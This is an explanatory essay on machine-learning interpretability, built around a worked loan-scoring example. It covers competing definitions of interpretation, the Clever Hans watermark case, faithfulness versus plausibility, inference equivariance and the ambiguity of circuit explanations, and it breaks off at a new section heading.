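# Interpretation as Translation: Turning What AI Models Compute into Terms People Understand

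## What a model puts out and why it needs translating

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make trained models understandable to people. It exists because these models work entirely in numbers. A computer converts the input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a paragraph of text, into numbers. The model does arithmetic on them and produces more numbers, each attached to a category such as "boat" or "approve". People then have to connect those numbers with something they can understand. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) calls this step interpretation and defines it as mapping an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of.

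Many of these models are classifiers. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. It computes a class score for each class, which measures how strongly the input counts towards that class. Most classifiers rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so that people can treat them as probabilities. A simple rule, such as choosing the class with the highest score, then produces the decision.

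An imaginary lender provides a case small enough to work through by hand. The lender's model uses three facts about an applicant:

score = income − 1.5 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at address − 1

Income is in thousands a month, and the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. The multipliers are the model's weights (income has a weight of 1). In practice, a computer would find them by fitting the formula to records of past loans. Suppose an applicant has an income of 2, two missed payments and five years at the same address. The score is 2 − 3 + 1 − 1 = −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

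To get a probability out of this, the lender puts the score z through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of −1 becomes about 0.27. Statisticians call a model of this form logistic regression, and banks really use it. According to Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, it had become the industry's default by the 1990s and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since. (Real scorecards usually predict default instead of approval.)

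An applicant who learns only the 0.27 can't tell what led to it. Someone with no income, no missed payments and a brand-new address also scores −1 and gets 0.27. So does someone who earns 3.5 thousand a month, has five years at the address and has missed three payments. The first person needs a job and the second needs to catch up on bills, but the model adds everything into one score, so the result doesn't show which problem an applicant has.

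The number is also hard to interpret by itself. When a model chooses between two classes, a score of 0.27 is too low for a class to be picked, but a photo classifier with a thousand classes might pick "boat" with that score because every other class scored less. A number between 0 and 1 doesn't have to match any real frequency either, which is why Kanziga and colleagues add a separate correction step, called calibration, to their lending model.

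The formula helps the refused applicant. Anyone who has it can see that income added 2, the missed payments subtracted 3, the address added 1 and the constant subtracted 1. This is transparency in the plain sense of access to how the model works, and it is easy to provide here because the whole model fits on one line.

### Layers and activations

A neural network consists of many small formulas, called neurons, that are much like the lender's and are arranged in layers. As Montavon and colleagues describe it, a neuron receives numbers from the previous layer, computes something like a weighted sum of them, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. One common function replaces negative values with zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it holds while the network processes a particular input. In a classifier, the final layer has one output neuron for each class. To turn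 these neurons' raw values into class scores, the network usually raises e to each value and divides each result by their total, so that the scores add up to 1. The lender's model is the smallest possible case, a single output neuron connected directly to the input.

Adding even one layer between the inputs and the output makes a model much harder to read. A rival lender's model might have two intermediate neurons, where one computes income minus missed payments and the other computes missed payments minus 0.2 × years at address. Both replace negative results with zero, and the output neuron subtracts the second value from the first. For the refused applicant, the activation is (0, 1) and the score is −1, the same as before.

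In the original model, a further missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 1.5 points. In the rival's model, it lowers this applicant's score by 1 point, but it lowers the score by 2 points for someone with the same payment record and address history and an income of 4, because both neurons change for the richer applicant. The lender can no longer print a single amount for a missed payment in a table, even though this network has only two intermediate neurons.

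In a real network, training determines what the intermediate neurons compute. *Deep learning*, a review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), describes the features that typically form when the input is an image. The image arrives as an array of pixel values. Features in the first layer tend to detect edges at particular orientations and places, and those in the second tend to detect small arrangements of edges. A third layer may combine these arrangements into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect whole objects as combinations of parts. Engineers didn't design these features, so researchers worked out this description by studying finished networks. It is simplified, because many neurons in real networks don't fit any label of this kind.

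By the last layer, the network has turned the photograph into a few class scores. A person can look at the input image, but Montavon and colleagues describe the neurons at the top as "abstract (i.e. we cannot look at them)". The output neuron for "boat", for example, produces only a number for each picture.

The size of modern networks makes this harder. They commonly have millions or billions of weights, and the largest now have trillions. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) presents as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts). Only some of these are active for each piece of text, but the model card from Kimi still puts that number at 104 billion. Reading them at one per second would take a person about 3,300 years. Christoph Molnar, whose textbook chapter *Methods Overview*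 surveys the field, thinks a network that performs millions of multiplications per prediction is already too large for anyone to follow from input to output, even with every weight available.

A language model is also a kind of classifier, even though it puts out words. Its classes are the possible next pieces of text, about 160,000 of them in Kimi K3. The model scores every piece, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Everything between the input words and the output words is activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, turns words into long lists of numbers and then produces words again at the end, and the numbers in the middle are difficult to decode. In Kimi K3 such a list has 7,168 entries, and with 93 layers that makes roughly 667,000 numbers for each piece of text. So a readable answer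 doesn't establish how the model arrived at it. If the lender gave the application to a language model and got back a sentence giving the two missed payments as the reason, the sentence might well be true, but someone would still have to check it against the computation that produced it.

### Built to be readable, or read afterwards

There are two broad ways to get a model that people can follow. The first, as Molnar explains, is to restrict the training procedure so that it can only produce readable models, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree. The second is to train whatever model works best and then apply a post-hoc method, which is any method for studying a finished model. Some post-hoc methods ignore the inside of the model and record how the output changes when the input changes. An outsider could study the rival lender's model this way by submitting the same application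 with different incomes. Other methods examine the neurons and their activations directly. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), most techniques for language models are post-hoc.

Lending shows why people use the first approach. Supervisors like scorecards because each weight corresponds to a risk factor that an auditor can inspect. Kanziga and colleagues contrast scorecards with boosted trees, a popular method that adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees and has no table of weights to give a regulator. Banks have still moved towards the newer methods, at least partly. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that 54% of European banks were using AI for credit scoring and creditworthiness assessment as of November 2024, although logistic regression and closely related methods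 still dominate default modelling.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) summarises her reasoning that a post-hoc account only approximates a model's logic and may misstate it, which may mislead people who rely on the account. Rudin also holds that readable models can often perform about as well as opaque ones when the data are well processed and the features are meaningful.

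The results in Kanziga and colleagues give mixed support to Rudin's claim. They measure accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random member of the target class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a standard set of Taiwanese loan data, logistic regression scores about 0.72 and boosted trees about 0.78. On survey data from four East African countries, used to predict who has a bank account, they score about 0.85 and 0.87. Rudin's claim looks fair for the East African data and rather optimistic for the Taiwanese data, though a defender could reply that better features might have closed the gap.

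Kanziga and colleagues try to get both readability and accuracy by adding a correction from boosted trees to a scorecard. The combination matches the trees' accuracy on the Taiwanese data. But by their measure, the scorecard accounts for at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of the borrowers they tested. On the East African data, the predictions that rely most on the opaque correction are more common among rural people than among urban people, by 18 percentage points. A model can therefore be readable when it scores some people and much less readable when it scores others.

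Molnar admits that the line between the two approaches is blurry. Even the lender's one-line formula needs some interpreting afterwards. Another year at the same address always adds 0.2 to the score, but it raises the refused applicant's probability from 0.27 to 0.31 and that of someone with a score of 3 by less than 0.01. Length also matters, because few people could hold a regression with hundreds of features in their heads, even though they could read it line by line. Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is very simple, such as a very short tree, and perhaps not even then.

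### One decision or the whole model

Accounts of a model also differ in scope. A local account covers one decision, while a global account covers a whole class or the model's behaviour across all its inputs. For the refused applicant, the local account is that two missed payments subtracted 3 points and income added only 2. The global account is that one missed payment cancels out 1,500 of monthly income for every applicant. Linear models are convenient partly because both accounts can be read directly from the formula.

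With a network, local and global explanations differ. In the rival lender's model, a further missed payment would lower the refused applicant's score by 1 point, but this does not hold for applicants in general. The average drop over all applicants would be a correct global figure, but it might describe hardly any of them.

Montavon and colleagues raise a further difficulty with global accounts of a class. The class may contain members so different that no single typical example represents them all. The lender's refusals include the person with no income and the person with three missed payments, and an average of the two would resemble neither. Montavon and colleagues respond by taking a particular input and asking which of its features make it representative of the class, instead of asking for a good example of the class.

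*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* observes that much work on language favours local accounts because individual predictions are easier to inspect and validate. Molnar finds local methods useful for examining odd cases, such as the prediction with the largest error, and global methods more useful for improving a model. The refused applicant wants to know about one refusal. A regulator, however, might suspect that the lender's emphasis on years at an address works against people who move often for work. The regulator would need to know how the model treats applicants in general, which even a good explanation of one refusal can't show.

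## What interpretation means: a mapping into a domain people can read

Montavon and colleagues separate two terms that many researchers use interchangeably. Interpretation is the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". This interpretable domain, or more simply the readable domain, might consist of pictures or words. An explanation is the "collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to one decision.

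For a network that recognises boats, an interpretation of the class "boat" could be a picture of what the network has learned to recognise as a typical boat. An explanation would cover the network's decision about one photograph, often as a heatmap that colours the pixels that most strongly support that decision. A heatmap can mark whole regions or separate the colour components of a single pixel. For a text, an explanation can highlight words. Both kinds of explanation need a domain people can read, because they select parts of it.

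### What counts as readable

Montavon and colleagues count images and texts as readable because people can look at images and read texts. They exclude abstract vector spaces such as word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model, because the individual numbers need not mean anything to a person. They also exclude undocumented inputs, such as sequences with unknown words or symbols.

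Lipton (2018) similarly argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people can give each part of a simple model an intuitive meaning only if the inputs have one. Anonymous or heavily engineered inputs may not. Suppose the imaginary lender had bought its data from a broker who labelled the columns A, B and C. The formula would be just as short, A − 1.5 × B + 0.2 × C − 1, but the refused applicant would learn only that B took away 3 points and would not know what to do about it.

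The 2017 definitions are also meant for what Montavon and colleagues call functional understanding, which means describing how a model behaves without working out what happens inside it. A functional account of the rival lender's network would describe which applicants it refuses and which facts make the difference, while a mechanistic account would describe what each of the two intermediate neurons computes. The functional goal is more realistic for a network with billions of weights. But two networks that make the same decision about each applicant would get the same functional account, even if they worked quite differently inside.

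The definition's wording is broader than this goal. A predicted class is only one example of an abstract concept, and an activation is just as abstract, so the definition also fits methods that translate a network's internal states. Some researchers have since defined interpretability to include a system's inner workings. According to MedGIFT's *Article on a global taxonomy of interpretable AI published in AI Review*, a multidisciplinary group that met in April 2021 agreed to call an AI system interpretable if people can "translate its working principles and outcomes" into language that humans understand.

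### Rival definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, adapted a dictionary definition of "interpret" by adding a person. They call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it "in understandable terms to a human". This drops the requirement for a mapping, so a model that people can already read, such as a short decision tree, qualifies without any translation. It also doesn't specify what makes terms understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim know this, and complain that much of the field relies on "you'll know it when you see it". They would rather test understanding by experiment. In one kind of test, people receive an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* includes a similar definition, by which a model is interpretable to the degree that a person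 can consistently predict its result.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a ...". This adds causes and makes interpretability a matter of degree. It also excludes justification, which argues that a decision was good without describing how the model reached it. However, a picture of a typical boat would no longer provide much interpretability, because it doesn't give the cause of any decision.

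Miller also draws on psychology and philosophy to argue that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The refused applicant may be asking why the lender didn't approve the loan, and the two missed payments are a good answer. But suppose a neighbour with the same payment record and the same five years at one address earns 3 thousand a month and gets a loan. The neighbour's score is 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is just enough. If the applicant is asking why the lender approved the neighbour and not them, the answer is income. A list of the features that contributed to the refusal would be the same for both questions. It would satisfy the 2017 definition of an explanation, but on Miller's account it might not answer the applicant's question.

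Lipton doubts that interpretability is a single concept. Researchers want it for trust, fairness, clues about causes and other reasons, and Lipton argues that these goals call for different properties in a model. The main distinction is between transparency, which takes several forms, and post-hoc explanation. Humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, because nobody can follow the workings of a colleague's brain, but colleagues can usually give reasons for their decisions. On this view, the 2017 definitions cover only post-hoc interpretability. Lipton's argument is a convincing warning against calling a model "interpretable" without saying in what sense, but it gives no rule for deciding whether a particular picture or sentence is an interpretation.

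Researchers don't all define "explanation" and "interpretation" the same way. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, list a dozen sources that define one or both terms, then add their own definitions. For them, an explanation describes facts about a model, and interpretation means assigning meaning to that description. A heatmap, for example, is no use to someone who doesn't know whether red marks high values or low ones. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for connecting them with what physicists already know. Their "explainability" is much closer to what Montavon and colleagues call interpretation. Gambhir and colleagues base their definitions on common usage and accept that it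 is still an open question whether the definitions are good ones.

### Turning one explanation into a better one

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reverse the order of the 2017 definitions. They argue that every neural network already has an explanation. Anyone could list the input values, all the weights and the rule that the highest score wins, and the output would follow by deduction. A bigger network makes the list longer, but the output still follows from it. However, nobody can understand the list. They see interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get another, more understandable one.

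They sort interpretations in three ways, mostly with examples from a system that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms:

| Distinction | One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| How much changes | Total: every part of the explanation changes, including the statement of what it explains | Partial: some part stays the same, usually what it explains |
| How much it covers | Global: it covers everything the original explanation covered | Local: it covers only some of those cases |
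| How closely it matches | Approximative: it gives nearly the same results in a simpler form | Isomorphic: it has the same structure in a more familiar form |

An explanation of the mammogram system might refer throughout to a variable *v*. If someone learns that *v* stands for radiologically white tissue and substitutes that phrase everywhere, the interpretation is total, because even the claim being explained changes. The interpretation is partial if a doctor keeps the original claim about a mammogram and finds simpler reasons for it. Someone could also keep the claim and the reasons but replace a long proof with a shorter one.

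The other two distinctions are easier to see in the rival lender's network, where both intermediate neurons replace negative results with zero. For applicants who get a positive result from both neurons, the whole network reduces to one line:

score = income − 2 × missed payments + 0.2 × years at address

This interpretation is local because it works only for those applicants, but it is exact for them. A single formula of this kind for all applicants would be global but could only be approximate. Erasmus and colleagues describe a similar choice with decision trees. A tree can match a network as closely as anyone likes, but a tree that closely matches a useful network tends to be so large that it is little easier to understand than the network.

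The taxonomy is useful because it shows what a translation may have lost in becoming readable. But it defines interpretation more loosely than Montavon and colleagues did in 2017, because they require that people be able to read the result. By the taxonomy's definition, a list of a million weights is an interpretation of a list of two million if a person finds the shorter list even slightly easier to understand.

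### Does interpretation run the other way?

Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, object that the 2017 definition conflicts with intuition. People generally start with something concrete, such as an image or a text, and arrive at its more abstract meaning, as when someone reads a tweet and decides that it is sarcastic. Montavon and colleagues go in the opposite direction, from the abstract class to the image.

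Blandfort and colleagues accept that the definition may work for its original purpose. Their own version keeps the mapping but lets it start and end in any domain. Every mapping also belongs to a "bearer", which can be a person, a group or a computer model. Under this definition, an image classifier is an interpreter too, because it maps photographs to classes.

They are right about how people normally use the word, but another ordinary use fits the 2017 definition well. A court interpreter translates testimony so that the judge can understand it, even though neither version is more abstract than the other. Montavon and colleagues use "abstract" in a similar way, for things that people can't look at.

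The two accounts also describe different steps of the same process. A researcher turns the class "boat" into a picture, and then a person looks at the picture and decides what it means. The 2017 definition covers the researcher's step but takes the person's for granted, which is a gap because people can misread a picture. The broader definition has a drawback too. If a classifier interprets a photograph whenever it outputs "boat", then "interpretation" no longer refers specifically to the work of making classifiers understandable. The bearer seems the most valuable part of the proposal, because it requires anyone who talks about an interpretation to name the interpreter.

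### The horse and the copyright tag

Some classes seem to need no translation. If a model has a class called "horse", people can read the word, and a word is a text. The label might already be an interpretation under a literal reading of the 2017 definition.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a case where the label was badly misleading. They compared two classifiers, a neural network and one using an older technique called Fisher vectors, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on categories such as "horse" and "car". The network's heatmaps pointed to the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps pointed to the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source.

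About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The photographs were collected automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures in particular often carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used the photographs didn't notice this for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the heatmaps by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while the network's hardly changed. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier switched from "car" to "horse". This is strong evidence because it shows that the tag changed the decision, as well as being highlighted on a heatmap. It is also functional evidence in the 2017 sense, since the edits required no knowledge of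 the classifier's inner workings.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group the heatmaps for all the horse pictures and found that the classifier used four strategies to recognise horses. It looked for a horse and rider, for hurdles and other riding equipment, for a tag in upright pictures, or for a tag in wide ones. The neural network also used a shortcut for aeroplanes, relying partly on the plain blue borders that the software had added to make the pictures square.

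Psychologists call this the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was reading the questioner's posture, which its correct answers hadn't revealed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) includes the story as a precedent for judging newer methods that translate activations into sentences.

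So a class name can't serve as an interpretation. People chose the word "horse" when they labelled the photographs, but an interpretation has to translate the concept the model learned from them. For the Fisher vector classifier, that was something like "a horse and rider, some riding equipment or a tag in the corner". The case also counts against defining interpretability as the ability to predict a model's result. Anyone who guessed "horse" for every picture of a horse would usually have predicted this classifier's output correctly, at least on photographs from the same collection, without understanding what it was doing.

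### Ultrasound and unknown languages

The next difficulty is that a domain may be readable only to people with experience. The 2017 list includes images, but most people see only grey shapes in an ultrasound scan. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Scene Graph for Ultrasound Image Explanation and Scanning Guidance*, point out that reading these scans takes substantial experience. The same organ can look different when the settings change, and the picture is a narrow slice with no depth. If a model marked a suspicious patch with a heatmap, a layperson would learn little beyond where the patch is.

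Li and colleagues therefore translate the scan again. Their system finds up to five structures in a picture of the neck and describes how they relate, for example that the jugular vein is next to the carotid artery. A language model then turns these relations into sentences. In their reference text for one scan, the vein is "contiguous with" the artery and "superior to" a vertebral body. It's not obvious that a layman would find this much clearer than the picture, and the results don't show whether one would, because experts graded the summaries. One small language model wrote that the vein partly encloses the cartilage ring of the windpipe, when the relations it was given put the thyroid in that position. A layman could easily read that sentence but would have no way of noticing the mistake.

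A text in a foreign language raises the same problem. If the lender sends its reasons in Hungarian to an applicant who reads only English, the letter is a text, but to that applicant it is a sequence of unknown words, which Montavon and colleagues exclude. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone can understand an English sentence but not its equivalent in another language, so even a perfect match in content doesn't help a reader who lacks the language. A Hungarian speaker would find the same letter clear. Readability therefore depends on the particular reader as well as the text or picture, and a list of readable domains can only include things that many people can read.

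### Correct, and for whom?

Under this definition, a translation can be readable but wrong, like the label "horse" and the sentence about the jugular vein. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes one test, which compares a translation of the model's answer with the answer a person would reach from translated inputs. There is no agreed standard yet, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats the formal conditions for calling a model interpretable as an open question.

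It also doesn't specify who "the human" is. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), which restates the 2017 definitions, understanding depends on the recipient's cognitive abilities and expertise. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that the time available matters too, since a bedside decision allows much less time for study than a scientific project. A radiologist, the engineer who built the model and the patient may look at the same heatmap, but only one of them may be able to read it.

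## When a translation is correct

Researchers judge a translation by its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, because a translation can have either one without the other.

Suppose the imaginary lender tells the refused applicant that their income is too low for the amount they want to borrow. The applicant would probably believe it, since lenders do refuse people for that reason. But the loan amount isn't in the lender's formula, so it can't have affected the decision. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. By contrast, "It chose 'horse' because of the copyright tag" was faithful for some of the classifier's decisions, but few people would have believed it before they saw what happened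 with the edited photographs.

Developers can easily produce plausible but unfaithful explanations by accident. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes systems in which an extra component explains each decision. This component is trained on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to write like a person, but its explanations may not match what the model computed. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that language models have a similar problem when they explain their own answers. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings, which may favour appealing explanations over accurate ones.

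Plausibility is also easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people whether an explanation convinces them, but they can't directly observe a network's reasoning to check the explanation against it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they therefore use proxies for faithfulness. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

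*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

### Two routes to one answer

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes an exact condition, inference equivariance, for when a person's understanding matches a model's behaviour. It involves a model m, a person's own way of reaching an answer, h, and a translation τ that puts the model's inputs and outputs into the person's terms. The model is interpretable for that person if, for every input x,

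τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, the model computes a result and someone translates it. On the right, someone translates the input and the person works out the answer.

In the lending example, the translation turns the three input numbers into a description of the applicant and the score into "approve" or "refuse". Suppose a loan adviser expects the lender to approve people unless they have missed two or more payments. The adviser's rule and the model give these answers for four applicants:

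| Income, missed payments, years | Model's score | Model's decision | Adviser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | −1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3, 0, 5 | 3 | Approve | Approve |
| 5, 2, 5 | 2 | Approve | Refuse |
| 1, 1, 2 | −1.1 | Refuse | Approve |

They agree on only two of the four. The rule leaves out income, which is high enough to make up for two missed payments in the third row and too low to make up for one in the fourth.

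The same model would pass the test with a colleague who applies the full formula, because the colleague would match it on every applicant. By this definition, a model is interpretable only relative to a user. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, given the right user and translation.

Interpretability also comes in degrees, because the two routes may agree for only some inputs. For applicants with five years at their address, the model's score is income − 1.5 × missed payments. Among these applicants, the adviser's rule correctly predicts the model's output for everyone who earns at least 1.5 thousand a month but less than 3 thousand. But the model uses income to score them and the rule does not include it, so the rule has behavioural faithfulness for this group without explanatory faithfulness.

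Nobody can establish inference equivariance for a large model by trying cases, because agreement on past applicants doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. To be certain, someone would have to check every possible input, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of inputs. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. (*Foundations of Interpretable Models* mistakenly puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80.) A computer that checked a billion pictures a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

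Some post-hoc methods add a second condition. Suppose a bank builds a small decision tree that imitates its network, and the adviser studies the tree. The tree has to match the network, and the adviser's understanding has to match the tree, so someone has to check both.

### Concepts and sound translations

We can avoid the giant table by describing the inputs with a few concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* requires these concepts to keep all the information about the answer and to be fewer than the input features. Someone who knows the concepts would then learn nothing more about the answer from the rest of the input. For example, if a model decides whether a handwritten digit is even, the single concept "which digit it is" could be enough. The table would have ten rows, and one check on a 7 would cover every picture that the model treats as a 7.

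In this framework, a concept pairs a set of sentences with a set of objects. The objects are all those for which every sentence in the set is true, and the sentences are all those that are true for every object in the set. For example, let the objects be the four applicants and the available sentences be "has missed two or more payments" and "earns at least 3 thousand a month". The first sentence is true for the applicants who earn 2 and 5 thousand. The second isn't true for both of them, so the first sentence and these two applicants form a concept. Both sentences are true only for the applicant who earns 5 thousand, so the two sentences and that applicant form a narrower concept.

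A translation is sound if the new sentence is true of the same objects as the original. "Has been in arrears at least twice" would be a sound translation of the sentence about payments, but "Earns less than 3 thousand a month" would not be, because it is true of a different pair of applicants.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* combines these ideas in a theorem: someone can verify inference equivariance in fewer steps than the full table takes if, and only if, a suitable set of concepts exists and the translation is sound for every concept and for the answer. The "if" part is easy to follow because K yes-or-no concepts have at most 2^K combinations to check. The "only if" part is less convincing because its proof counts rows in a table, which doesn't rule out faster methods, such as comparing two linear formulas weight by weight.

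The theorem also assumes that the translation is sound. Much of the work is in showing that the model's concept of a 7 covers the same pictures as a person's, and there are still 2^100 possible pictures. In practice, developers compare the two concepts on examples, which doesn't give the certainty that the full table would.

A sound translation can be hard to find because a model's own labels may be misleading. In one example from *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a model with Latin labels uses "unum" (one) for pictures of zero and "nulla" (none) for pictures of one. Translating "unum" as "zero" is sound, and under that translation the model correctly identifies which digits are even. But anyone who read the labels as ordinary Latin would swap the two concepts. Several such assignments may fit the training data equally well, and then people need further information to choose between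 them.

In a successor paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) conclude that being able to predict a model's output is necessary for interpretability but not enough. They add three conditions: the model should discard irrelevant details, its concepts should mean the same as the person's, and it should belong to a class of models that the person can reason about. For example, someone who can reason only in weighted sums would need a linear model. *The Standard Interpretable Model* also assumes a user with limited reasoning ability. Gauderis and colleagues agree that these conditions work well for designing readable models, but object that they are hard to apply to a finished network, which may not satisfy them.

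### Translating theories and translating parts

Logicians defined interpretability long before machine learning researchers did. In 1953 Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson called a theory T interpretable in a theory S if some translation turns every theorem of T into a theorem of S. A standard example is the translation of arithmetic into set theory, where zero becomes the empty set and every other number becomes the set of all smaller numbers. "2 + 2 = 4" then becomes a theorem of set theory.

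This work inspired the definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, which presents inference equivariance as a special case of it. In logic, a theory has infinitely many theorems, but they all follow from its axioms, so if a translation preserves logical structure, logicians only have to prove the translated axioms. A trained network doesn't come with axioms, so agreement on some inputs needn't carry over to others. The definition in logic also doesn't require S to be more familiar than T, and hardly anyone would find "2 + 2 = 4" easier to understand as a statement about sets.

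*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), translates a model's internal parts as well as its inputs and outputs. It represents a model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes for computations. An interpretation maps some of these parts to terms that people understand. Its abstract side gives a variable a meaning, such as "brightness", and its concrete side gives meanings to the variable's values, such as "dark" for 0 and "bright" for 1. Every part of the lender's formula has such a meaning, but in a typical neural network only the inputs and outputs do.

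Gauderis and colleagues build on this and require a part's label to agree with what the part does. For example, one intermediate neuron in the rival lender's network computes missed payments minus 0.2 × years at address. Missed payments have the larger weight, so someone who looked only at the connections might label this neuron "missed payments". But if an applicant has missed one payment and has five years at the same address, the neuron's value is 0. "Missed payments not offset by time at the address" would be a better label.

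They also want each description to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error. This excludes descriptions like "a mathematical function", which is useless because it is true of every neuron. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest.

### Many accounts of one network

Several accounts of the same network can pass such tests and still contradict each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1. The network had two intermediate layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for the researchers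 to search exhaustively.

The researchers found 85 circuits, parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logical steps in about 536 different ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 accounts, most of them incompatible with each other. The researchers also searched the network for two candidate procedures for computing XOR. Both fitted perfectly, and when the researchers altered the neurons' values, the output changed as expected under each procedure.

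The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Real models have to do many things at once, so they might be less ambiguous than these toy networks, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

An overly powerful translation can cause the same problem. Someone could use the lender's formula to sort applicants into "in good standing" and "not in good standing", and give the adviser only those descriptions. The adviser could then match the model every time by approving everyone in good standing, without understanding anything about the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any procedure if the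 translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also got a perfect match with untrained language models with random weights, on a task about who receives something in a sentence.

Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear translations, but networks may store some information in a form that a linear translation can't recover. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match. This suggests researchers should report both how well their translation fitted and how complicated it was.

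*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about GPT-2 small, an early language model. Mahale searched for circuits behind one behaviour using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced a result. Pairs of these results led to different summaries 73% of the time. The most common summary (41%) was that the behaviour came from many components in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it came from a few components in the late layers.

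Part of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs still disagreed, versus 38% for random circuits. The method finds something real, but an engineer who relied on one analyst's settings could easily look in the wrong part of the network. The study covers only one model and one task.

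More recent language models show a milder form of the problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small models questions that take two steps to answer, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz then replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". In 17 of these, two groups of the 12 neurons with no neuron in common could each cause this change alone.

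These alternatives appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing some of the results, so this is only weak evidence that confident answers have fewer competing accounts.

It may not always matter that an account isn't unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a loan refusal agree on what would get the loan approved, the applicant can use either. An engineer who wants to change how the network works has more reason to care which account is right.

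### Quine's rabbit

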